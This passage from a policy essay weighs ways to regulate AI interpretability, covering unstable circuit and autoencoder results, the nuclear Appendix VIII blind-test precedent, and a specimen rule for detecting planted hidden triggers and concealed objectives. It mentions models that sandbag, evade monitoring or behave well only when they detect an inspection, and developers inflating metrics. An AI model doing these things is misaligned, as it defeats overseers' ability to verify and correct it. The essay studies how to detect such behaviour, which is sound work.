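A company following Mahale's protocol would declare every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then report how many of the settings agree. This is attractive for a regulator, which would not have to decide which setting is correct. But because the company draws up the list, it could declare three nearly identical settings and probably get perfect agreement. Somebody independent would therefore have to judge whether the list was wide enough, which requires much of the technical judgement that the protocol is supposed to make unnecessary.

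### How much of the disagreement matters

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of having everyone make the same choice on one point. Standardising the evaluation metric lowers the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Standardising any of the other choices doesn't lower it by much more than three percentage points.

Circuit size makes a larger difference. The circuits in the study had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the smallest and largest unsurprisingly led to different statements. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. In about one pair in four, the statements still differed on whether the behaviour belonged to the early, middle or late layers.

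If analysts gave only two different answers, a flip rate of 27% would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16, which would pass at the 20% tolerance. But the 27% is an average over two very different groups. Among circuits with 5,000 or more connections, every setting led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large reach into almost every part of the model. Analysts would agree completely on these circuits, but the circuits are too big to narrow anything down. Among those with 2,000 or fewer connections, the fuller statement differed in 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on size.

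The discovered circuits do contain information, since their flip rate for the fuller statement was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for the same number of randomly chosen connections.

These numbers may not hold for other models. They come from a single-author preprint that tested one task in one small, old model. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the preprint appeared, and says the effect of scale is untested. One of the four metrics also supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rejected so many circuits from the other three. The flip rate gives every combination of settings equal weight, but analysts tend to use popular defaults, so two analysts might agree more often than two randomly chosen combinations.

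### Different circuits for the same computation

A more basic objection is that two circuits may look different and still describe the same computation, in which case the disagreement is superficial.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this pattern in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a sequence, so that given "A B C D … A B C", they should continue with D. The researchers ran circuit discovery three times per model on each of five sets of words, four grouped by frequency from rare to common and one mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed from band to band, but connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their method could detect a real difference,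 they trained small models in which two rules did depend on different components, and the method detected the difference.

Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences on average. However, Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits tended to have similar success rates but succeed on different sentences.

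This answers only part of the objection. A third of the circuits in the sample had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the sentences right. Circuits that barely perform the task are unlikely to succeed on the same examples, and a sensible regulator would exclude them before comparing anything. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were accurate. Both results could also be right, because the two studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the input words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

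Even a superficial disagreement is a problem for a regulator. If two companies file different circuits, an official cannot tell from the filings whether their models work differently or their analysts chose different settings. As a remedy, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the circuit discovery several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

### Features that come and go

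Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because their features depend on an arbitrary choice, the random numbers from which training starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder with a different random seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a better result on GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they occupied much the same region of its activation space in every run. The autoencoders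 seem to have divided up that region differently each time.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants a general description of what a model represents, but less so for someone looking for a hidden trigger. The unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and Barez and colleagues also report that rare features vary most between runs. Triggers are rare by design, so if a feature for one exists, an inspector may well find it in one run and miss it in the next. However, neither of these works tested planted triggers.

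### Sparse autoencoders after 2024

A named technique can also fall behind quickly, as sparse autoencoders show. By mid-2024, researchers had used them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A legislator who asked that summer for the most promising interpretability method might easily have been told to require sparse autoencoders by law.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training data. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders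 on several other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, but they did not rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

Later in 2025 the same DeepMind team released a large new collection of these tools for the Gemma 3 family of models, with an autoencoder for every layer of models up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used sparse autoencoders to study complex behaviour. Yet Google DeepMind confirms in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on such tools remained a lower priority. So the technique became less favoured for detecting harmful requests but remained in use for exploring what a model does.

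A rule from 2024 that said "use a sparse autoencoder" would thus have held up well or badly depending on its purpose. If the aim was to detect harmful requests, developers would have had to keep running the weaker method while a better one that needed fewer resources was available. They could have used both, but complying with the rule would still have taken computing power and staff. Barez and colleagues report that training a set of cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers all of a model's layers together, took about 3,844 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips for a model with nine billion parameters. The computing power required rises steeply with the size of the model.

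Legislation moves more slowly than research. The DeepMind team changed its priorities within about a year of the technique's rise, whereas the first high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act will apply more than three years after its adoption. A regulator could update a list of techniques faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and could treat the list as a safe harbour. Someone would still have to measure how well each technique performs to notice when one had fallen behind.

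### Fixing every setting

Defenders of prescription have a good reply to the evidence on instability. Besides naming a technique, a rule can specify the software version, the metric, the test sentences, the random seed and every other detail, just as the EU's Code of Practice specified 256-bit encryption.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses a shared set-up for its own studies: 256 examples to find a circuit, another 256 to evaluate it, and a fixed seed. It also repeats the discovery on three different data samples and reports how much the resulting circuits overlap. A regulator could copy this set-up into a rule and require every filing to include the overlap figure.

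Another option is to require a procedure that is stable by design. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it is relevant often enough across many random trials, and abstains on borderline cases. Across 40 runs on each of 100 categories of photograph, the circuits for the same category overlapped by an impressive 97.3% on average, but the runs differed only in their random seeds. In Mahale's grid, the seed selected the test sentences and accounted for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the flip rate. A method that is stable only across seeds would do little to help analysts who disagree about the metric.

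A rule that fixes several settings together should do better than one that fixes a single setting. Mahale's table standardises one choice at a time, so it gives little evidence about fixing two or three together. The replacement signal and the altered sentence together explain 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and size mattered a great deal, so fixing both might remove far more disagreement than fixing either alone. If a rule fixes every setting, and every analyst runs the same code on the same model, the flip rate falls to zero.

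That agreement restores the advantages first claimed for prescription. An official can rerun the analysis and expect the same result, and can compare filings from different companies. If two filings differ, the models differ in some respect that the procedure detects.

However, analysts can agree on a wrong answer. If a law required every analyst to write "early layers, distributed", the flip rate would also be zero. For GPT-2 small, some settings lead to the early layers and others to the late ones. A regulator that fixed the settings would be choosing between those answers, and the flip rate would not show whether it had chosen the right one.

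Barez and colleagues assess stability and causal validity separately. They assess stability by changing things that should not affect the result, such as the seed or the wording of a prompt. They assess causal validity by intervening on the model. If the parts in the circuit produce the behaviour, removing them should damage it, keeping only those parts should preserve much of it, and unrelated behaviour should hardly change. A prescriptive rule would be better if it also required these tests, but they apply only to behaviour the analyst has already seen.

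Fixed public settings also make it easier for developers to game the metrics. Mahale cites earlier work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two of the four metrics in the grid, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can be inflated without changing a model's predictions or the explanations. A developer under pressure to file a good score could inflate those two.

The short paper *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025) argues that interpretation tools need quality assurance of their own before anyone uses them to assure the quality of an AI system. Many of them are statistical estimators and so have errors, and their output often does not correspond to any well-defined property of the system. Under the paper's proposal, a company that recommends a tool would have to state the tool's purpose, what its output means and how that output serves the purpose, as well as the tool's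 assumptions, its expected accuracy and the ways it might fail. For example, if a tool gives a range for each prediction and claims that the true value falls inside the range 95% of the time, the company should have evidence for that claim from a large and representative set of cases or from a mathematical proof.

The same demand would require a company that uses a probe for hidden triggers to report the probe's detection rate. The company can't learn that rate just by running the probe exactly as the rule prescribes. Nuclear regulators had the same problem when inspectors followed the prescribed ultrasonic procedures and still missed cracks.

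## The case for requiring demonstrated detection

A regulator could name the failure types that matter, such as hidden triggers, rather than a technique, and accept any method that finds them in a blind test on models with planted failures. If the developer's inspectors found enough of the failures with few enough false alarms, the developer could use their method on its real models.

Under a detection requirement, officials would no longer have to choose among the thousands of defensible settings that Mahale counted. Developers would choose their own settings, and the blind test would measure how well they worked. A developer with a better method could switch to it as soon as it passed the test. For example, nobody would have had to keep using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests once simple probes had outperformed them.

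The closest precedent is the ultrasonic inspection of American nuclear reactors, where regulators tried detailed instructions first.

### How detailed instructions failed

Technicians use ultrasound to look for cracks in a reactor's pipes and pressure vessel. They move a probe along a weld, send pulses of sound into the metal and study the echoes. A crack produces an echo, but so does the shape of a healthy weld, so the technician has to tell the two apart.

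The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the code for this work. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), written by engineers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the code developed. The first edition of the relevant part appeared in 1970. Early editions prescribed how to calibrate the equipment, which angles to use for the sound beam, how to scan, which echoes to record and how to measure a flaw. ASME had adapted these instructions from manufacturing practice and assumed that enough detail would make inspections reliable. Nobody had tested the instructions on the kinds of crack that develop in a working reactor.

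Leaks and trials soon cast doubt on that assumption. In 1975 leaks from cracked pipes led the NRC to shut down all the country's boiling-water reactors for inspection. Inspectors later missed large cracks that were already leaking, for example at the Nine Mile Point plant. In round-robin trials, where several teams examine the same specimens, the prescribed methods had a low probability of detecting flaws in some common types of stainless steel. One reason was that technicians calibrated their equipment on machined notches, which return much stronger echoes than real cracks.

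Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which ran some of these trials for the NRC, then developed an improved procedure with more effective probes, taught the teams what echoes from real flaws look like, and had them evaluate every signal above the background noise. The teams did little better on another blind test. The researchers concluded that no written procedure could describe precisely how to distinguish a crack's echo from one caused by the weld's shape.

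Interpretability researchers make similar judgements, for instance when they decide what a feature in a sparse autoencoder represents. The reactor trials are a reason to doubt that a longer rulebook would make those judgements reliable.

### A test of people, equipment and procedure together

Until the 1980s the industry checked each part of an inspection separately. Employers certified their own technicians, and an instrument qualified if it was calibrated and its display responded evenly to signals. Neither check showed that a particular technician would find a crack with a particular instrument.

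In 1984 the NRC drafted a requirement for blind tests and presented it to the industry. Industry representatives agreed that inspections had to improve, but they wanted ASME's committees to write the rule instead of the NRC. ASME published it in 1989 as Appendix VIII, which calls the test a performance demonstration. For stainless-steel pipe welds, the test works like this:

- The examiner divides the welds into stretches at least three inches long, without marking them, and includes at least two sound stretches for every cracked one.
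- All the flaws are cracks, not machined notches, and at least three-quarters are of types that tend to return weak echoes.
- At least half of the cracks lie where the shape or surface of the weld makes them harder to recognise.
- If the procedure is meant to find stress-corrosion cracks, at least four of the cracked stretches come from pipes removed from real plants.
- The number of cracks varies from one test to another, and candidates never learn how they did on a particular specimen.

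A technician tested on ten cracks must find at least eight and may miss no more than one stress-corrosion crack. The test also limits false alarms. Without that limit, a technician could pass by reporting cracks everywhere, as Heasler and Doctor (2004) point out in *Broadening Appendix VIII to Include Non-UT Inspection Processes*.

The procedure and equipment must pass a harder test, which requires detecting every crack in the equivalent of three technicians' test sets, or 30 out of 30 if each set has ten. ASME added this stage because the original rule approved an instrument and procedure once one person had passed with them, and in some cases no one else had been able to.

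The industry ran the tests itself, so the companies being examined paid the examiner, although the NRC reviewed the tests. In 1991 the US nuclear utilities set up and funded the Performance Demonstration Initiative. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works for the utilities, administered it. EPRI's *Guideline for the Implementation of Appendix VIII and 10CFR 50.55a* (2000) lists its duties, which include designing and making the specimens, testing the candidates and keeping the register of those who passed. EPRI gave its first tests in 1994. The NRC assessed the programme in 1995, raised 13 issues and eventually accepted the industry's answer to each.

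Federal regulations made Appendix VIII compulsory only in September 1999, and the deadlines for different components ran until November 2002, 18 years after the NRC's draft. By 2012, according to Inspectioneering Journal's *EPRI Performance Demonstration Program Turns 20 Years Old*, EPRI had qualified more than 100 procedures and given individuals thousands of tests, and 11 countries had adopted its approach at least in part.

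### What a pass fixes in place

The developer of an ultrasonic procedure has a lot of freedom before the test. Appendix VIII accepts any calibration method, for instance, as long as the procedure describes it and the system then passes. The developer has much less freedom after the test, because the result applies only to the system that passed.

The code therefore lists *essential variables*, the features of an inspection that could change how well it works. They include the instrument's make and model, the scanning pattern, the maximum scanning speed and the criteria for telling a flaw from the weld's shape. They also include the type, maximum length and maximum number of connectors of the cable between the probe and the instrument. A procedure may give a range for a variable, but it must then pass at both ends of the range. The procedure must qualify again before inspectors can go outside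 that range. Small substitutions are exempt, such as a replacement probe whose beam angle is within three degrees of the original's.

Because of these provisions, Heasler and Doctor describe Appendix VIII as a compromise between prescriptive and performance-based rules. A technician in the field still follows fixed instructions, but the company chose them, passed a blind test using them, and can replace them by passing another test.

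Software fits this scheme less well. When a supplier revises the software of a qualified system, the examiner either retests the system on fewer flaws or has someone analyse the changes. The NRC admits that it is hard to keep the code current with advances in equipment. An AI regulator would have a harder time, since interpretability tools are almost entirely software and their developers may change them every week.

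### Whether inspectors got better

The NRC compares detection rates for stainless-steel pipe welds in three round-robin trials, held in 1981, 1985 and 1990, with EPRI's test results up to 2001. Detection was worst in 1981, moderately better in 1985, and better again in 1990 except for very small flaws. EPRI's candidates did better than the teams in any of the three trials, both when only those who passed are counted and when those who failed are included. The second comparison is more informative because leaving out the candidates who failed raises the group's detection rate.

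The NRC calls this clear evidence that performance demonstration made inspections more reliable. It is good evidence, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Detection was already improving before Appendix VIII existed, although some of the improvement by 1985 may have come from an earlier NRC qualification test for stress-corrosion cracks. Equipment also improved over the same 20 years. The figures describe people who knew they were taking a test, and the NRC has very little usable data on how the same people perform in a plant.

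Qualified inspectors have still missed cracks. At the North Anna plant, ultrasonic inspection failed to find stress-corrosion cracks in a weld between two different metals, and workers discovered five of them only while preparing the weld for repair. The NRC traced the failure to several causes, including the probe's design, the use of manual inspection and how the plant had used a mock-up of the weld.

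Another problem was the choice of flaws in the test. Appendix VIII was aimed at cracks that develop in service, so it left out flaws from a component's manufacture. The NRC believes that inspectors later mistook some of these harmless older flaws for stress-corrosion cracks, and that plants made expensive repairs they didn't need. It also expects new kinds of damage to appear, and in 2013 the code had no procedure for adding them to the test. A performance-based rule for AI would have the same weakness, because passing the test wouldn't show an ability to detect a failure type that the examiner left out.

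### A specimen rule for AI

A rule for AI modelled on Appendix VIII might read as follows. The figures are only illustrative.

1. *Failure types.* Before releasing a large model, the developer must inspect it for hidden triggers, concealed objectives, deliberate underperformance on tests, knowingly false answers and attempts to evade monitoring. The regulator publishes a definition of each.
2. *Qualification.* The developer may use any inspection method that has passed a blind test. The examiner prepares planted-failure models of each type, mixes them with sound models in secret proportions, and never reveals the results for individual models.
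3. *Detection.* For each failure type, the test must show a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence.
4. *False alarms.* The test must show that the whole inspection raises a false alarm on at most 5% of sound models, with 95% confidence.
5. *Resources.* Inspectors may spend no more staff time and computing power on each test model than they will spend on a real one.
6. *Requalification.* The developer records the essential variables of its method. It must take a new test if it goes outside the ranges that passed, or if the regulator adds a failure type. It may attempt the test twice a year, each time on new models.

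The essential variables would probably include the version of the tool, the layers it reads, the score at which it raises an alarm, and any other AI model that labels the features. An ultrasonic procedure also has to state which materials and thicknesses it covers, and an AI procedure would have to state the size and design of the models it covers. Since each model needs its own probe, developers would have to qualify their procedure for building probes rather than a finished probe.

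Reactor pipes change little over decades, so one qualification can last a long time. But a developer's next model may well be larger than any in the last test, or have a different design. Each major release might then need a new test, and somebody would have to plant failures in models of the new kind.

The test limits the inspector's resources because an inspector with unlimited time might pass and then spend much less time on the real model. But this limit can make the test very slow. If a team spent the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests on each of 200 test models, it would need about 16 years. Either several teams would have to work in parallel, or the inspection would have to be largely automatic.

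### How many models the test needs

The examiner wants to rule out the possibility that a poor method passed by luck. Suppose that a method finds each planted failure with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least *c* failures out of *n* is

*P*(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *d*ᵏ (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *c* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The NRC calls a graph of this chance against *d* a power curve. ASME's committee used such curves to compare possible tests.

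To show a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence, a test must give a method whose true rate is only 90% less than a 5% chance of passing. If the examiner allows no misses, the chance of passing is *d*ⁿ, where *d* is the method's true detection rate and *n* is the number of defective models. Since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, the test needs 29 defective models, and the inspectors must find them all. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 46 defective models, and the inspectors must find at least 45.

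The table gives the chance of passing these two tests and the smaller ones that the NRC discusses.

| Pass mark | True detection rate 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 93% | 99% | over 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 74% | 91% | over 99% |
| 29 of 29 | about 0% | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 45 of 46 | about 0% | 5% | 32% | 92% |

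The large tests keep out weak methods but also reject good ones. A tool that really detects 95% of hidden triggers, well above what the rule requires, passes the 29-model test only 23% of the time. A developer would need a tool that detects nearly every trigger to be fairly confident of passing.

Retakes weaken the test. A method with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-model test on a single attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with new models each time. The specimen rule therefore limits the number of attempts.

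To show with 95% confidence that a tool's false-alarm rate is below 5%, the examiner needs to test it on 59 sound models and get no alarms, because a tool with a 5% rate would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. This test is also severe, since a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would pass only 55% of the time.

The rule covers five failure types and requires 90% detection for each, so the examiner needs five sets of 29 defective models, or 145 in total. The same 59 sound models can serve for all five types, which brings the total to 204 models. But the developer must pass all five detection tests, and even a tool that detects 99% of every failure type would do so only 23% of the time. Using 46 defective models of each type and allowing one miss per type raises that chance to 67%, but requires 85 more defective models.

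ASME's committee faced the same choice and decided against large tests, mainly because of the cost of specimens and the candidates' time. According to Heasler and Doctor, it designed the pipe test to show a detection rate above 50% with about 95% confidence. For reactor vessels it wanted a rate of 80% but accepted 75% confidence. Both rates are below the 90% in the specimen rule. The committee meant the test to screen out poor inspectors, and it relied on a separate appendix to ensure that candidates already had training and experience. It had evidence that replacing poor teams with good ones would prevent more leaks than making good teams excellent. It also worried that too hard a test would leave the industry short of inspectors.

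An AI regulator could copy the two stages of Appendix VIII. The tool and its procedure would be put through the long test once, and each team that used them would take a short one, such as finding 8 of 10 failures. According to an analysis reported by the NRC, reactor inspectors who pass both stages perform better than the short test alone would suggest. The short test would be a poor safeguard by itself, because an inspector who finds only half of failures on average would pass it about one time in 20.

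### Models made from the same recipe

These numbers all depend on the results for different test models being independent, and they may be far from independent. An examiner might make 29 defective models by training 29 copies of one language model in the same way, changing only the trigger phrase. If that kind of training leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, an inspector who knows the trace will find all 29, while one who doesn't may find none. The examiner would then learn little more from 29 results than from one.

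Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the examiner makes *n* models in groups of *m*, with the same recipe within each group, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then the test is worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent models. With 30 models from six recipes, five from each, and a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth about ten. Ten hits out of ten would show a detection rate of only about 74% with 95% confidence. If all 30 came from one recipe, the test would be worth about two.

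An examiner who wants to show 90% detection across different ways of planting a hidden trigger needs about 29 different methods, and about as many for each other type of failure. It isn't clear that researchers know 29 substantially different ways to give a model a concealed objective. The examiner would also have to keep the methods secret and replace them as they leaked. Even a perfect sample of methods would not show whether planted failures resemble those that arise by accident.

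Plants sometimes remove cracked pipes, which reactor examiners can then use in their tests, but AI examiners have no comparable supply of models whose concealed objectives arose naturally.

### What an alarm would mean

A method can pass the test and still produce mostly false alarms if nearly all real models are sound. If 1% are defective, as in the earlier example of 1,000 models, and the method only just meets the specimen rule, about 15% of its alarms are true.

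A regulator therefore shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that a model is defective. Automatically banning release after an alarm would mostly block sound models, and it would give developers a strong reason to use the least sensitive method that could pass. A regulator could instead require the developer to investigate the alarm and report what it found, but the rule would have to state this explicitly.

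A stricter limit on false alarms would help, since about 48% of alarms would be true at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the examiner would need to test 299 sound models without a single alarm.

Another option is to confirm each alarm with a second inspection that works differently. If both inspections have the rates in the specimen rule and their errors are independent, about 77% of the models that both flag are defective. But this procedure detects only 81% of defective models. The errors also might not be independent, especially if the same unusual feature of a sound model triggers a false alarm in both inspections.

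The false-alarm limit also has to apply to the inspection as a whole. If a developer runs a separate search for each of the five failure types, and each search has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of sound models will set off at least one alarm.

### When no method can pass

Nobody has yet shown that any method would meet the specimen rule for all five failure types. If no method can, a strict regulator would have to forbid every new release, and a lenient one would have to drop the requirement. The nuclear industry found another way to handle tests that nobody could pass.

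Some welds are accessible from only one side because a fitting blocks the other. The 1999 regulation required inspectors of stainless-steel pipes to show that they could find flaws on the far side of such welds, which no available technology could do reliably. EPRI instead offered a "best effort" test, in which inspectors showed that they were using the best technique available. EPRI acknowledged that this did not satisfy the regulation. The inspector's certificate included the limitation, and the plant had to list the far side as not covered. The plant could ask the NRC for an exemption where it needed one.

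Cast stainless steel was a harder case. Appendix VIII reserved a place for a test on it, but in 2004 Heasler and Doctor reported that the test was not in force because no effective ultrasonic method existed. Appendix VIII still had no test for it in 2013.

An AI regulator could adopt the same practice. A developer might have a qualified method for detecting hidden triggers but none for concealed objectives, and would have to say so publicly. This disclosure would prevent the developer from presenting an untested inspection as reassurance, though it wouldn't make the model safer. There is also a danger that exemptions would become routine.

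The regulator could also run the first tests without a pass mark. The industry did this when it began testing how well inspectors could measure the depth of stress-corrosion cracks. According to the NRC, about 30 candidates took the test before anyone set the criteria, and the choice of criteria depended partly on how many people would be able to pass. A pass mark chosen this way reflects what inspectors can do, which may be less than safety requires. But a first round of AI tests would at least replace guesses about detection rates with measurements.

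### A rule that may not require interpretability

A developer could satisfy the specimen rule without looking inside a model. Its inspectors might find all 29 hidden triggers by trying millions of prompts or by having another AI system question the model for days. Someone who wanted a law on interpretability would see this as a serious defect.

Supporters of performance-based rules can reply that the rule is meant to let developers choose their technique, because the public only needs the triggers to be found. If outside testing finds them at lower cost, also requiring interpretability would waste effort that could go into other safety work. Orgad and colleagues suspect that outside testing can't find hidden triggers. If they are right, developers who rely on it will fail the test and have to try interpretability, even if no law names it.

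The reply depends on a test that is fair to every method and hard enough for each. Heasler and Doctor considered this problem when the nuclear industry wanted to replace some ultrasonic inspections with visual inspection or with eddy currents, which detect flaws by their effect on an electric current in the metal. They argued that prescriptive requirements for ultrasound cannot apply to another method, but that a performance-based requirement can. The old pass marks can stay if the new method must find the same flaws at the same rate and the test flaws produce a realistic response under that method.

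A test of visual inspection needs flaws with realistic openings at the surface, because a camera responds to the width of a crack's opening, while ultrasound responds mainly to the crack's depth. A camera also can't see buried flaws, so Heasler and Doctor would require anyone who proposes visual inspection to justify ignoring them.

The equivalent of a buried flaw in an AI model is a failure that ordinary testing is unlikely to set off. If every hidden trigger in the test were a short phrase of common words, an automated search through phrases might pass easily and then miss a trigger that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances. Such a test would unfairly favour methods that probe the model from the outside. A test could also unfairly favour interpretability if the examiner always planted failures with the same brief training, because that training might leave traces in the activations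 that are easy to find.

A stronger argument for naming interpretability is that internal evidence may have value that a detection rate doesn't measure. It might show what caused a failure and so help the developer repair it. It might also be harder for a model to manipulate. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends, but hiding what it is computing may be more difficult, although nobody has established this in general. A government might also want to support interpretability now because it could become important later, even if outside testing works better today.

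The first of these benefits can become part of the test. Appendix VIII requires inspectors to measure cracks as well as find them, because a plant needs to know how serious a crack is. The NRC gives the measure of error as

RMS error = √[Σ(*m* − *t*)² / *n*],

where *m* is the measured size of a flaw, *t* is its true size and *n* is the number of flaws. For stainless-steel pipes, the error may not exceed 0.75 inches for length or 0.125 inches for depth. An AI examiner could similarly ask inspectors to name the trigger phrase or describe the concealed objective, and give no credit for a bare report that something is wrong. Outside testing might still pass, but only if it supplied the information that the regulator wanted.

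An examiner can also test for manipulation by including models trained to behave well whenever they detect an inspection. But no detection test can support a technique that is not yet competitive. A government that wants to provide that support could pay for the research directly, or it could require developers to plan interpretability work and report what they learn.

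## The case for requiring plans and disclosure first and specific rules later

A law that requires developers to plan their inspections and report on them can take effect before anyone knows which techniques work or has built a blind test. The developer decides how to look for hidden triggers and concealed objectives, writes down its reasons, follows its plan, and revises it when the evidence changes. Officials or outside reviewers check the plan and the work. Supporters expect more specific rules to come later, once researchers know enough to write them.

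### Why fixed rules may not fit

Coglianese and Crum make this case for AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare rules that require a specific action or result to guardrails, which stand beside a road whose course is already known. A required probe and a required 90% detection rate would both be guardrails. They compare management-based rules to leashes, which let a dog explore but protect nobody unless someone holds the other end. These rules let a firm choose its methods but require it to keep watching.

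To prescribe a design or a safety test, regulators need a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for well-understood reasons. AI systems differ in their purposes, network designs, training data and training settings, and developers keep changing all of these. The harms differ too. Coglianese and Crum's examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona and social media feeds that recommended self-harm material to a teenager, and it is hard to imagine a single design standard that would have helped with both.

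A rigid rule can also hinder work on the problem it addresses. If a law bans developers from using any data on race, a model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the developer may find the discrimination harder to notice. An interpretability rule could have a similar effect if staff spent their time running a required tool that could not detect the model's defect.

The argument from variety is weaker for interpretability, since the largest models are fairly alike. Coglianese and Crum accept uniform tests for narrow tasks, such as braking in a car. A blind test for hidden triggers is similar, since an examiner can define the task and count the errors however many uses the model has. The argument from change is stronger, because a developer can rewrite a plan much faster than a government can rewrite a rule.

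Coglianese and Crum suggest that, as well as requiring plans, a law might require chatbots to respond in a set way when a user asks how to commit self-harm, for example by giving details of a crisis line. That risk is specific and the right response is fairly clear, which is not yet true of concealed objectives.

### What an interpretability plan would contain

Coglianese and Crum describe a duty under which a firm documents its system's uses and goals, identifies possible failures and harms, and then repeatedly plans, acts, checks and corrects. Regulators can see the documents and training information, and outside auditors can review the plan. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer in the Arizona case might have told the company to test more at night.

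Coglianese and Crum discuss interpretability as a way for people to oversee AI, but do not propose making it compulsory. Their treatment of another technique is a useful model for interpretability rules. A system that reads chest X-rays may learn to rely on the timestamp in the corner of the image, and its developer can counter this by training it on records of where radiologists look. Coglianese and Crum would have firms consider this method and explain whether and how they will use it, but would not require them to adopt it.

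A duty to consider interpretability and explain the decision might cover the points in this table. The answers come from two imaginary developers.

| The plan must state | An answer that tells a reviewer little | An answer that a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures the developer considered | "Misaligned behaviour" | Hidden triggers and concealed objectives, but not deliberate underperformance, for which the team has no test |
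| Which methods it chose, and why | "A range of methods, including interpretability" | A probe on three layers, because it found 34 of 40 planted triggers when automated prompting found 22 |
| Known blind spots | "No method is perfect" | The probe missed every trigger that depended on the date, and nobody has tried it on models that use other software |
| Who acts on a finding | "The safety team reviews all results" | The head of safety receives every alarm within a day and can stop the release, and only the board can overrule that decision |
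| When the plan changes | "Regularly" | Before each new model, and within 30 days of learning that an inspection missed a failure |

A developer that does no interpretability work would have to say so and defend the choice. California's SB 53 does not specifically require this. The second developer's probe has a detection rate of 85% on the developer's own test. It would fail a rule requiring 90%, but under a planning rule the developer can keep using it while the regulator learns how well it works.

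The row on who acts covers what the developer does once it has found a trigger, which a detection rule leaves out. A plan can also specify how the developer handles a finding that fits no listed failure type, such as an unexplained feature that activates whenever the model discusses its own training.

Coglianese and Crum would make the duty stricter for a firm with a bad record, for instance by requiring more frequent monitoring or the regulator's approval of its plan. They leave open whether firms should give such information to the regulator alone or also to the public. The row on blind spots gives a reason to disclose less to the public than to the regulator, because a full public list would show anyone who wanted to plant a trigger where to hide it.

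### Amodei's case for disclosure

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of Claude's developer Anthropic, called for much more interpretability research. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a tendency to deceive and many other problems. But he opposed a law requiring companies to use interpretability to inspect their models, arguing that the practice was still so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should tell them to do.

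Amodei's figures support that judgement. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, the researchers had found roughly 3% of the concepts at most.

He proposed instead requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which behaved more responsibly. He expected this to start a "race to the top".

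That race would happen only if customers, investors or employees read the disclosures and acted on them. A company that did no interpretability work could comply just by saying so. Anthropic also stood to gain from comparisons between companies' disclosures, since it had made interpretability central to its research from the start. However, a mandate would probably have hurt less-prepared rivals more than disclosure would, so Amodei was not simply arguing for the rule that suited his company best.

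His objection is strongest against prescriptive rules, since a detection rule need not name a technique.

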